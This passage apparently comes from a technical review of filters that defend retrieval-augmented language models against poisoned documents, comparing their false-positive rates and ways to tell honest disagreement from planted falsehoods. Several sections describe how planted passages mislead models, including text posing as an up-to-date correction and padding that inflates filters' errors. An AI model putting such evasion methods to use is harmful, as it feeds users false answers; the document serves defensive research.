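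How much a passage changes the answer depends on the model. Du and colleagues found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models accepted false statements less often than smaller ones, while the chat-tuned Qwen3 models mostly kept accepting them at every size tested. A model that resists contradiction will also tend to resist an honest update, so the passage's score stays low but the answer remains out of date. Changing the model that writes the answers can therefore change which honest passages the filter removes, even if the documents and the threshold stay the same.

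A passage may also be flagged because it is unlike the data used to fit the filter. ZKIP isn't fitted to any passages, so this can't affect its score directly. It can still affect the decision, because someone has to choose the threshold and $\lambda$. A threshold chosen on questions with answers of a few words may be wrong for questions that need a paragraph, because ordinary rewording changes the cosine more in longer answers. A trained classifier is more vulnerable to this problem because it learns only from its training passages.

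### When every answer is a guess

When no passage answers the question and the model guesses, all the scores can be high. If one of five passages is planted, removing one at random then discards an honest passage 80% of the time. If the filter uses a threshold instead of removing the highest-scoring passage, all five might exceed it, so the builder has to decide whether the filter may remove every passage. Kumar and colleagues assume that the correct passage exists somewhere in the collection, but the retriever may still miss it. In a company's private documents, the correct passage may not exist at all, because users ask about things nobody has written down.

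This problem would mostly disappear if the model responded that it couldn't answer, because six versions of "the documents don't say" are nearly identical and every passage would have a stability close to 1. Models differ a lot in how likely they are to respond this way. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts that the models had no means of resolving, Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% and OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2%. Instructing the model to respond this way when it can't answer is an easy precaution, although nobody seems to have measured its effect on an output-change filter.

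A filter that scores each passage by how much removing it changes the model's answer can wrongly flag two honest passages that conflict. The model might decline to answer from the full set but answer confidently when either passage is removed. Both passages would then score high, even though declining was reasonable.

### A limit on what answers can reveal

So far the fault might seem to lie with ZKIP's particular formula. Some false positives would survive any change to it.

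On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. That evening, a system might have retrieved four older passages naming Altman as chief executive and one new report naming Murati, and only the new report would have been up to date. A year later, with Altman back in the job, an attacker could plant the same report, and the system could retrieve it with the same four passages. The model, the question and the text are identical in both cases, so whichever passages the filter removes, the answers will also be identical, apart from random variation. But the filter should keep the report in the first case and discard it in the second.

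No rule that reads only the answers can do that. Whatever it does with the report in one case, it will do in the other, or do with the same probability if the rule involves chance. For honest and planted passages that match in this way, the share of honest ones removed must equal the share of planted ones caught:

$$\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} = 1$$

A filter that removes 5% of these honest passages will miss 95% of the planted ones. Better embeddings, a different $\lambda$ or removing passages in pairs won't help, because the answers contain nothing that distinguishes honest passages from planted ones.

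The limit still matters when the match is only approximate. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the honest and planted cases in the probability of any result the filter could observe. By a standard result in statistics, the share of honest passages removed and the share of planted passages missed add up to at least $1 - \delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a filter that removes 5% of the honest passages must miss at least 65% of the planted ones.

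The argument assumes that the filter reads only the model's answers and their probabilities, and that an honest passage and a planted one produce the same answers whichever passages are removed. The second assumption will often be false. A model that can name the head of OpenAI without retrieval may assign a false name a lower probability, or mention that the sources conflict. Planted text may also be worded more forcefully than honest text and make the model's confidence unusually high. An output-change filter can therefore do better than chance on average. It will do worst where the model was trained on little relevant text, as with recent events and private documents, which are the main reasons for using retrieval. An attacker can also write planted text to resemble an honest report.

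The better of Kumar and colleagues' supervised classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.814, meaning that it ranked a random poisoned passage above a random clean one about 81% of the time. It used more than the model's answers, so this result doesn't show that the answers alone contain enough information. Three of its eight features compared those answers with the correct one, including whether removing the passage turned a wrong answer into a right one. Unlike $s_i$, that feature indicates whether removing the passage improved the answer, but a working system can't calculate it without already knowing the correct answer. In the simpler classifier, the two most important features were the passage's position in the search results and its similarity to the question, neither of which comes from the generated answers.

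Telling the two Murati reports apart requires information from outside the answers, such as a trustworthy publication date or a fresh search for other reports from the same day. In the Michael Jordan example, the text of the documents helps separate the professor from the false birth year, because the passage about the professor describes a different person, while the passage with the false birth year contradicts a document about the same person. Knowing how common attacks are can't distinguish honest passages from planted ones, but it can show which filtering error does more harm. If 10 out of 1,000 lone dissenting passages are planted, a rule that removes all 1,000 discards 990 honest passages to stop 10 attacks. Any information used to tell passages apart also has to be hard to forge, since an attacker who can write a false report can put a false date on it.

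## How often filters remove benign passages

Measured false-positive rates for poisoning filters range from well under 1% of benign passages to 67%. The document collection, the number of retrieved passages and the attack used in the test all affect the rate, so a single figure for a filter can mislead. ZKIP's false-positive rate has not been measured directly.

### ZKIP's lost gold passages

Kumar and colleagues ran ZKIP with the two embedding-based retrievers described earlier and with BM25, which matches keywords. In the table below, the adversarially trained retriever is the one that learned to rank poisoned rewrites below the originals. With 1,000 questions, a fall of 0.001 in Recall@5 means that one more question has lost its gold passage:

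| Retriever | Poisoning | Recall@5 without ZKIP | Recall@5 with ZKIP | Gold passages lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean-trained | 10% | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0 |
| Clean-trained | 30% | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained | 10% | 0.319 | 0.314 | 5 |
| Adversarially trained | 30% | 0.318 | 0.274 | 44 |
| BM25 | 10% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0 |
| BM25 | 30% | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 |

Nearly all the losses occurred with the adversarially trained retriever at 30% poisoning, where ZKIP removed 44 of the 318 gold passages that the retriever had found, or 14%. At 10% poisoning it removed 5 of 319, or 1.6%.

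Kumar and colleagues attribute these losses to benign passages that dominate the answer because they are opinionated, unusual or uniquely informative. That doesn't explain why the clean-trained retriever lost none of its 256 gold passages at 30% poisoning on the same questions. The two retrievers return different passages, but it is hard to see why only one would return such gold passages. Each condition used a single random seed, so an unreported difference between the runs is at least as plausible an explanation.

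Mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the gold passage's position in the results, was also identical with and without ZKIP in the four conditions without losses. If ZKIP had removed passages ranked above the gold one, the gold passage would have moved up and the average would have risen, unless the researchers kept the original positions. ZKIP may therefore have removed very little in those conditions.

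ZKIP lowers Recall@5 by 0.044, to 0.274, compared with the same retriever on the same poisoned collection without ZKIP. According to the paper's abstract, ZKIP keeps Recall@5 within 0.03 of the clean-corpus baseline, which is the clean-trained retriever's score of 0.282 on an unpoisoned collection. The loss against that baseline is 0.008, but only the first comparison isolates the effect of the filter.

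In the worst condition, ZKIP stopped about 13 successful attacks and removed 44 gold passages. The model may still have answered some of the 44 affected questions correctly from another passage or from memory, but Kumar and colleagues don't report answer accuracy. They also didn't run ZKIP on an unpoisoned collection, so its false-positive rate on clean queries is unknown.

Their supervised classifiers give a rough idea of how well ZKIP's signals separate poisoned from clean passages. The better classifier caught 79% of poisoned passages but also flagged 42% of clean ones. The simpler one caught 61% and flagged 46%. These are per-passage rates at the classifiers' own thresholds, so they aren't estimates for ZKIP, but they are poor given that the classifiers could also use features ZKIP lacks.

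### An attention-based filter

Another filter that looks for influential passages, the Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter), has a published false-positive rate. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) propose the filter in *Through the Stealth Lens*. It estimates influence from attention weights instead of leave-one-out answers. Attention weights are the numbers inside a language model that control how much each earlier token contributes when the model generates the next one. Choudhary and colleagues claim only that these weights approximate a passage's causal effect on the answer with little computation, not that they measure it.

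Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from token $i$ of the answer to token $j$ of the prompt, averaged over all parts of the model that compute it. The score of passage $z_t$ is its share of the attention that all $k$ passages receive:

$$\text{Score}(z_t) = \sum_i \sum_{j \in \text{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A_{ij}, \qquad \text{NormScore}(z_t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{Score}(z_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{k} \text{Score}(z_u)}$$

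$\text{Top}_\alpha(z_t)$ contains the $\alpha$ tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. Choudhary and colleagues tried $\alpha$ = 5, $\alpha$ = 10 and all tokens. A small $\alpha$ stops long passages from scoring high just because they are long.

The filter sorts the passages by score and calculates the variance of the scores. If the variance exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage and recalculates the scores. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed the share of passages that the operator assumes an attacker could plant. In the main tests, that share was 10% and there were ten passages, so the filter could remove at most one.

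With ten passages, the average score is always 10. One passage crosses the threshold when it receives about 25% of the total attention and the other nine share the rest equally. Either a planted passage or the only benign passage that answers the question can easily receive that much.

Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the variances in clean retrieved sets. If those variances were normally distributed, about 16% of clean sets would exceed the threshold. The measured rate was higher. On benign retrievals, the filter removed a passage for 24% of questions on average. Because it removed at most one of the ten passages per question, the false-positive rate per passage was about 2.4%.

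Choudhary and colleagues used 100 questions from each benchmark. RealtimeQA asks about recent news, in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. These results are for the version of the filter that counts all tokens:

| Model | Benchmark | Questions that lost a passage | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 11% | 81% | 76% |
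| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA, short answer | 26% | 72% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 36% | 62% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 9% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, short answer | 24% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 36% | 59% | 54% |

The threshold came from RealtimeQA questions answered by Llama 2, and the rate was 50% higher when the same model answered Natural Questions. Raising the threshold to 40 reduced the Natural Questions rates only to 27% for Mistral-7B and 24% for Llama 2.

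Choudhary and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy loss as only 4–6% on average. That is small compared with the loss from some other defences, such as RobustRAG's keyword version, which reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 81% to 58%. But the loss is large compared with the number of passages removed. Across the six rows of the table, the filter removed 142 passages and the models gave 31 fewer correct answers, about one for every five removals. Some of the loss may come from the filter's reordering of the passages, which happens even when it removes none. The ratio is also imprecise because each benchmark has 100 questions.

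They again report an average loss of 4–6% with Wikipedia passages, but these results vary much more. When the filter counted only the top five or ten tokens, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 lost between 5 and 16 percentage points. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions. When the filter counted all tokens, both models had exactly the same scores on both benchmarks as they did without it. Either the filter removed almost nothing in that setting or the table repeats the unfiltered results by mistake. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points throughout.

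When an attack had succeeded without a defence, the filter removed the planted passage 86% of the time on average.

### Text and agreement filters

Kumar and Sahaym provide the broadest comparison of per-passage rates. They applied ten filters to the same retrieved passages from four collections: general reference text for Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each collection had 40 test questions and ten retrieved passages per question, and PoisonedRAG's attack added five planted passages per question to the collection. The rates therefore don't directly measure how often the filters remove benign passages when a question is not under attack.

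This table includes six of the filters. The last column gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four collections:

| Filter | General | Medical | Financial | Legal | Mean false-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contradiction filter (ReliabilityRAG) | 45.8% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 79–100% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0–1% |
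| DRS | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% | 70–85% |
| Cheng and colleagues' filter | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 0–19% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 0–34% |
| Perplexity threshold | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6–100% |

The perplexity threshold has the lowest false-positive rate mainly because it removes so little. On two of the collections it missed every planted passage.

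The contradiction filter removed a larger share of the benign passages than of the planted ones on every collection. This is expected, because the method keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other, and up to five of the ten passages repeated the same lie. ReliabilityRAG is meant for cases where planted passages are a minority, so the test was harsh. But benign passages that disagree with several others risk removal for the same reason, whether or not those others are planted.

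TrustRAG's first stage clusters the retrieved passages and removes those that are too similar to each other, using fixed thresholds. It removed 1.4% of benign passages from the medical collection and 66.5% from the financial one, probably because financial reports resemble each other too much for those thresholds. A simple duplicate filter in the same comparison supports this explanation, since it removed 15% of benign financial passages and at most 0.5% in the other collections. A legitimate collection can therefore be out-of-distribution as a whole, even when no passage in it is unusual compared with the others.

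The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, by Cheng and colleagues, has a false-positive rate close to 10% because of the thresholds its designers chose. It flags a passage if the difference in perplexity between its two halves is in the highest or lowest 2.5% of a reference sample, if the higher of the two perplexities is in the top 2.5%, or if the passage's similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%. Those four tails add up to 10% if they don't overlap. The similarity test removes the benign passages closest to the question, which are often the most useful.

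That last test depends heavily on the choice of reference sample. Cheng and colleagues describe a random sample from the whole collection. Retrieved passages are by definition among the most similar to the question, so in a collection of millions, almost all of them would fall in the top 2.5% of such a sample and be flagged if the rule were taken literally. Kumar and Sahaym instead set the thresholds on clean retrieved passages, and the 9.8% rate applies to that version.

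### Re-implementations and released code

Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of the published filters in the table, so some of the errors may come from their implementations. They found one such error in DRS, which looks for passages whose embeddings are shifted in directions where clean embeddings vary little. They had fitted DRS on too few documents, and an earlier draft of their paper reported that it removed 94.5% of benign medical passages. The rate fell to 3.5% when they corrected this.

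Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's own Natural Questions passages. With five clean and five planted passages for each of 100 questions, TrustRAG's first stage removed 12.2% of the clean passages (95% CI 7.8% to 17.2%) and RAGDefender removed 5.2% (95% CI 2.0% to 9.0%). Kumar and Sahaym's re-implementations had removed 14.9% and 2.5% on the same benchmark, so they look reasonable for these two filters. There is no such check for the other filters.

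Kumar and Sahaym also used the released code to test how the rate depends on the retrieved set. PoisonedRAG's planted passages normally begin with the target question, which helps the retriever find them, but this test left that opening out. RAGDefender removed 7.0% of the clean passages when given all ten passages, and 24.6% when given only the five that the retriever ranked highest, about half of which were planted. The code and the planted texts were the same in both runs.

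An attacker can also raise the false-positive rate. In the medical collection, Kumar and Sahaym lengthened the planted passages with ordinary sentences from clean documents. Their version of RAGDefender then removed 59.9% of benign passages, up from 5.5%, and missed 40.5% of the planted ones. RAGDefender compares the retrieved passages with each other, so changing the planted passages can affect its decisions about benign ones. A false-positive rate measured under one attack may therefore not hold under another.

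Kumar and Sahaym left ZKIP out of the comparison because, they wrote, it "exposes no per-document decision or operating point". This is surprising because the ZKIP paper, which has the same first author, describes discarding the highest-scoring passage, which is a per-document decision. The discrepancy adds to the doubt about which removal rule ZKIP used.

Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, eight give a false-positive rate at the operating point, one gives a partial result, and twelve give none. The twelve seem to include RobustRAG, which doesn't remove passages, and DRS, which gives only its target rate. That would leave ten evaluations with no rate where one would be expected.

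### Screening the whole collection

A filter can also run before anyone asks a question. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of similar documents, because attackers tend to plant several for the same question. It links each document to the ten most similar ones and keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It then removes every document in a group of three or more that are all linked to each other.

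Across six collections, CleanBase removed 1.9% of benign documents on average. The rate was 0.1% on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and 4.0% on HotpotQA's Wikipedia passages. PromptGuard, a general detector of hidden instructions that Jin and colleagues used for comparison, flagged 27.9% of benign documents on average and 57.5% on HotpotQA. DataSentinel, another such detector, flagged 0.4% of benign documents but missed 98.4% of the documents from PoisonedRAG's standard attack.

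A rate of 1.9% is less reassuring when the filter screens a whole collection. CleanBase removed 1.8% of the roughly 2.68 million benign documents in Natural Questions, or about 48,000. A typical attack in the test planted 500 documents. Even if CleanBase caught all 500, about 99% of the documents it removed would be benign.

These rates also can't be compared directly with those for retrieved passages. Users may never need most of the 48,000 documents, but a passage removed after retrieval was among the best matches for a user's question.

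### Whether lost passages matter

Choudhary and colleagues accept a fairly high false-positive rate because they think losing a few benign passages rarely changes the answer when most of the retrieved set is clean, while a single planted passage can change it completely. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that benign documents across a whole collection overlap so much that removing some has little effect, and they report that CleanBase's false positives reduced the system's usefulness only marginally.

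Both arguments depend on redundancy. Choudhary and colleagues list it among the AV Filter's assumptions, requiring that the benign passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them support it. This is often true of well-known facts in a large public collection. If six of ten passages give the year a war ended, a system can lose any one of them and still answer correctly.

The assumption fails when a single passage contains the necessary information. In the earlier example of a shop's return policy, only one passage gave the 14-day limit for laptops. A filter that removed one of ten passages at random would lose that limit 10% of the time, but a filter that removes the most influential passage is likely to remove that one. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that when very few benign passages contain the correct answer, the AV Filter may remove them because they attract so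 much attention. The filter's errors are therefore not a random sample of benign passages, and it can have a low false-positive rate per passage but still remove important ones.

Redundancy protects a benign passage from ZKIP but makes filters that look for similar passages more likely to remove it. If three benign documents are similar enough to be linked, CleanBase removes all three, and the information remains only if another document contains it in a sufficiently different form. TrustRAG's results on financial text suggest that this is a real risk in collections of standardised documents.

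Retrieving extra passages can make up for some of the benign ones a filter removes. Cheng and colleagues' filter starts with more passages than the model needs, removes the suspicious ones, and takes the best of the rest. The model still gets relevant text, but it loses any fact that appeared only in a removed passage.

The usual accuracy tests also miss some of the harm. On benign retrievals, Choudhary and colleagues count an answer as correct if it includes the benchmark's accepted answer and leaves out the false one an attacker would want. In the Michael Jordan example, suppose the benchmark accepts only 1963. If a filter removes the passage about the professor, measured accuracy stays the same, but a user who meant the professor gets the wrong date. The same happens when a filter removes a minority view from a dispute and the benchmark accepts the majority's answer.

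The claim that lost passages rarely matter is probably right for popular questions with one answer that many sources repeat. Even there the loss isn't negligible, since the AV Filter loses about one answer for every five removals. The claim has little support for private documents, recent events, exceptions to general rules and questions with several valid answers.

### No breakdown by kind of passage

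None of these evaluations appears to report separate false-positive rates for opinionated, out-of-distribution and disputed-fact passages. The closest evidence comes from ArguAna, one of the six collections that Jin and colleagues used. It consists of debate arguments, so nearly all its documents are opinionated. CleanBase removed about 1.2% of them, less than its average for the six collections. This suggests that opinionated text isn't a particular problem for a filter that looks for groups of near-copies. The comparison doesn't test output-change filters, which respond to how much an argument changes the answer.

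Disputed facts are even rarer in the tests. Kumar and Sahaym point out that attackers often present a false claim as a correction, for example by writing that the latest data confirms it. An honest correction can look the same. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test with legitimate updates but cut it, and they state that their experiments never separate poison from a legitimate correction.

Overall rates can't fill this gap, because the passages most at risk may be a small share of the total. Suppose that 3% of benign passages disagree with all the others retrieved alongside them, and that a filter removes all of these and 2% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be 4.9%, which is better than most of the rates above.

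## Telling legitimate disagreement from false information

Before a filter removes anything, it could check why the retrieved passages disagree. The filter is meant to remove false passages, but if the question has two correct answers, removing a passage makes the response worse. This heuristic follows from Kumar and colleagues' explanation of ZKIP's false positives.

### Five types of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, distinguish five types of retrieved set by whether and why the sources disagree. Each type calls for a different response. The last column gives the number of queries of each type in their dataset:

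| Type | Example | Suitable response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---:|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? One source gives 10 April 1912 and another gives April 1912. | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
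| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some sources recommend it and others advise against it. | Report the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Sources give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One source gives the wrong date. | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

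Cattan and colleagues distinguish complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. For example, someone can accept that the bus is faster in one city and slower in another, but not that fasting is both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

The types cover most of the honest passages that a filter might wrongly remove. Passages that answer different readings of an ambiguous question count as complementary information. A newspaper column on congestion charges belongs under conflicting opinions, as does the survey that found the Amazon longer than the Nile, because that type includes contradictory research. Out-of-distribution passages have no type of their own, since the types describe disagreement, not unusual content. The specialist report on coffee and liver disease would probably count as complementary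 information, because it answers the question for a different group of people.

Misinformation in this sense can be accidental, unlike poisoning. The wrong date in the *Prison Break* example is the date of the season's last episode, so the error is probably an honest mistake. Removing the source would improve the answer but wouldn't stop an attack.

The dataset, CONFLICTS, contains 458 queries with an average of 9.2 Google Search results each. Two annotators labelled every query independently and resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Cattan and colleagues took the queries from existing datasets known to produce conflicts, so the proportions in the table don't reflect ordinary searches. They say there are few misinformation cases because real misinformation is rare among top search results. CONFLICTS is a good test of whether a model can recognise legitimate disagreement,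 but five cases are far too few to test whether it can recognise false information.

### What the response scores measure

Specifying the type seems to help most with questions of opinion. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode scored 36.2% with a plain prompt, 73.3% when it first predicted the type in a separate step, and 87.9% when Cattan and colleagues gave it the true type.

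These scores are the share of responses that another language model judged to have handled the disagreement in the way its type calls for, not the share that were correct. The judge matched human ratings on 89% of a sample of 100. Including the type in the prompt changed how the model being tested presented disagreement but had little effect on how often it found the right answer. On questions with a single correct answer, it included that answer 90.8% of the time with the plain prompt and 89.9% of the time when the prompt included the type.

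The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash in its ordinary mode and a differently worded prompt for the judge. The plain prompt scored 82.4% on questions of opinion, and the true type raised that to 97.1%. With a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted types gave no overall benefit, although true types still helped. The jump from 36.2% to 73.3% is therefore weak evidence of how much a working system would gain.

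Cattan and colleagues read a sample of the unsuitable responses and found that those answering questions of opinion either gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. A system that corrects this will give the dissenting passage more influence on the answer. An operator who adds conflict typing to improve the answers without adjusting an output-change filter could therefore increase the filter's false positives.

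### Predicting the type

A working filter has to predict the type of conflict from the passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models that Cattan and colleagues tested, predicted it correctly 65.3% of the time.

Khatri and colleagues tested smaller, cheaper alternatives called typed decision models. These take a text and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option without writing an answer. The tests covered all eleven such models that one commercial service offered in October 2026 and that could handle the task. Each model received the query and its search results, including each result's web address, title, snippet, most relevant section and, where available, publication date.

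On 406 test queries, the eleven models chose the right conflict type 50.0% to 67.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35% for always answering "no conflict". The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries and took less than a second per query, so neither price nor speed is much of an obstacle.

Accuracy varies by type. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a type's queries that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that type that are right. A perfect score is 100:

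| Type | Test queries | Eleven decision models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No conflict | 143 | 51.6–70.0 | 71.8 |
| Complementary information | 102 | 42.3–67.2 | 68.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 102 | 57.3–78.5 | 75.1 |
| Outdated information | 55 | 27.5–72.7 | 66.1 |
| Misinformation | 4 | 0.0–11.8 | 25.0 |

Khatri and colleagues also tried replacing the single question with five yes/no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct at once. One model, Jev 1.13, answered yes to that question almost as readily for matters of opinion as for complementary information, and then labelled 89 of the 102 opinion queries as complementary. This mistake would lead a system that writes answers to use the wrong style, but it wouldn't affect a filter that leaves both types alone. The single question was more accurate for every model, so it is the better starting point for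 a builder.

The predictions can also be unstable. Shuffling the search results changed the predicted type for 5.4% to 42.1% of queries, depending on the model. Some of those changes were random, since repeating the same request changed up to 9.4% of predictions.

Removing the publication dates did not significantly change any model's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the models recognise outdated sources by their content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". An attacker can use the same phrases. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested planted passages that dismiss the correct answer as outdated and present a false one as confirmed by the latest data. With one such passage per question, an ordinary RAG system gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Nobody seems to have tested how a conflict classifier would label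 these passages. It could plausibly label the conflict "outdated information", and the usual response to that type would be to accept the attacker's false answer.

### Detecting a planted falsehood

Because CONFLICTS contains so little misinformation, Khatri and colleagues made their own. They took 96 queries without a conflict and changed the correct answer in one search result to a plausible wrong one. The table shows how Gemini 3.8 Flash and three of the decision models labelled the altered sets, and how often they wrongly labelled the original sets as misinformation:

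| Model | Altered: misinformation | Altered: another conflict | Altered: no conflict | Original: misinformation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% | 19.8% | 28.1% | 3.1% |
| Jev 1.13 | 66.7% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 50.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 3.1% |
| Baseten Elephant-1 | 11.5% | 29.2% | 59.4% | 0.0% |

The models' probabilities were more informative than their labels. For ten of the eleven decision models, a random altered set got a higher misinformation probability than a random original set at least 75% of the time. Khatri and colleagues suggest choosing a probability threshold on separate data and acting when the misinformation probability exceeds it, even if another type is more likely.

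This test covers only simple substitutions in a single source. The sources in all 96 original sets agreed, so the test also doesn't measure how often the models mistake legitimate disagreement for misinformation, which is the error most likely to cause false positives here.

The typing prompt, which Cattan and colleagues wrote and Khatri and colleagues reused word for word, shows how easily a disputed claim could be labelled misinformation. Its example of misinformation is a source that names Tel Aviv instead of Jerusalem as the capital of Israel. Jerusalem's status has long been disputed internationally, so this is a poor example for teaching a model to distinguish disputed facts from false ones.

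### Several valid answers and a false one

A single label can't describe a retrieved set that contains two valid answers and a false one. RAMDocs, the dataset with the Michael Jordan example, consists largely of such sets. Wang and colleagues created the misinformation by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved passage with a wrong one of the same kind. They also included up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages per question. Each question has 5.5 passages on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

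Wang and colleagues also propose a method for these questions, called MADAM-RAG, which doesn't remove any passages in advance. It gives each passage to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers from that passage alone. An answer supported by only one passage therefore can't be outvoted at this stage. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if no agent changes its answer, and the aggregator then writes the response. In the Michael Jordan example, the method should keep both correct birth years and reject the false one.

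Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with an ordinary prompt containing all the passages. FaithEval tests misinformation alone and AmbigDocs tests ambiguity alone. Each cell gives the percentage of correct responses with the ordinary prompt, then with MADAM-RAG:

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
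| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate (MADAM-RAG) helped a lot when the passages contained only one kind of problem, but it improved results on RAMDocs, which mixes several, by only 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points. About two thirds or more of the responses still missed a valid answer or included a false one. Every method did worse with more misinformation. On questions with one passage for each of two valid answers, the ordinary prompt's score fell by 46% as the number of false passages rose to three. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed higher.

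The aggregator also made the system more cautious, and the share of valid answers it included tended to fall slightly. Wang and colleagues accept this because they think a false answer could do more harm than a missing one. Filter designers face the same trade-off, and a filter can easily remove a valid answer that only one passage supports.

An independent test was less encouraging. Korn rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and gave it ten passages for each of 921 Natural Questions queries. Even without an attack, it gave no answer 41.4% of the time, and its accuracy was 56.6%, compared with about 92% for ordinary RAG. The judge marked it as detecting more contradictions than the other systems, but only about half of such judgements were right. Some of the failures may come from the rebuild, since Korn used a different model from the original tests and had the agents read each other's full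 responses instead of the aggregator's summary. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten passages and three rounds, it needs thirty agent responses plus the aggregator's summaries, while ZKIP would need eleven generations.

### Labels for pairs of passages

A filter has to identify which passages conflict, as well as why. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from RAMDocs, labels each pair of passages separately, so five passages make ten pairs. A small classifier compares the embeddings of the two passages and predicts whether they conflict. If its confidence is below 0.7, a language model makes the decision instead. The classifier handled 73% of pairs on its own, and the combined system labelled 90.8% of pairs correctly.

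For factual conflicts, ConflictRAG then chooses the most credible source. For conflicts caused by a change over time, it prefers the latest source and mentions the change. For conflicts of opinion, it presents every viewpoint with its source.

When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the classification step from ConflictRAG, so that it treated every conflict as factual, the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. This is the most direct evidence that a system should identify the type of conflict before deciding what to do. A filter that keeps only passages that don't contradict each other scored 61.5%. These figures come from 500 questions, and GPT-4o inserted most of the conflicts. On naturally ambiguous questions, ConflictRAG scored 65.8% and the contradiction filter 55.1%. The researchers estimate that the judge's preference for ConflictRAG's layout may account for about 2.5 points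 of its lead.

Predicting the type of a pair was harder than detecting a conflict. The small classifier was right 74.3% of the time on the constructed questions and 65.7% on the ambiguous ones, and it did worst on opinions. It also has no category for complementary information. If the classifier labels the two Michael Jordan passages as a factual conflict, ConflictRAG will look for the more credible birth year when it should give both. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test the system against poisoning.

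### A removal rule based on type

No study appears to have combined conflict typing with an output-change filter. The rule below is an inference from the separate results, and its effect on ZKIP's error rates is unknown.

| Predicted type | What the filter does with a high-scoring passage |
|---|---|
| Complementary information | Keeps it, and the answer covers each reading |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Keeps it, and the answer reports each side with its source |
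| Outdated information | Holds it for a check of its date and source |
| No conflict | Holds it for a further check |
| Misinformation | May remove it, if its score exceeds the threshold |
| Uncertain | Asks a stronger model, then keeps or checks the passage |

The output-change score can't justify removing passages in the first two rows, because a good answer should change when one of its valid parts is removed. Outdated information needs more care because the newest passage may have the highest score simply by being the only one with the current figure, but an attacker can also present a planted passage as the newest.

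If the model finds "no conflict" and the passages really agree, none of them should change the answer much. A high score could mean that the model missed a contradiction, or that the passage adds a fact the others lack, such as the 14-day return limit for laptops. The filter needs more evidence to tell these cases apart.

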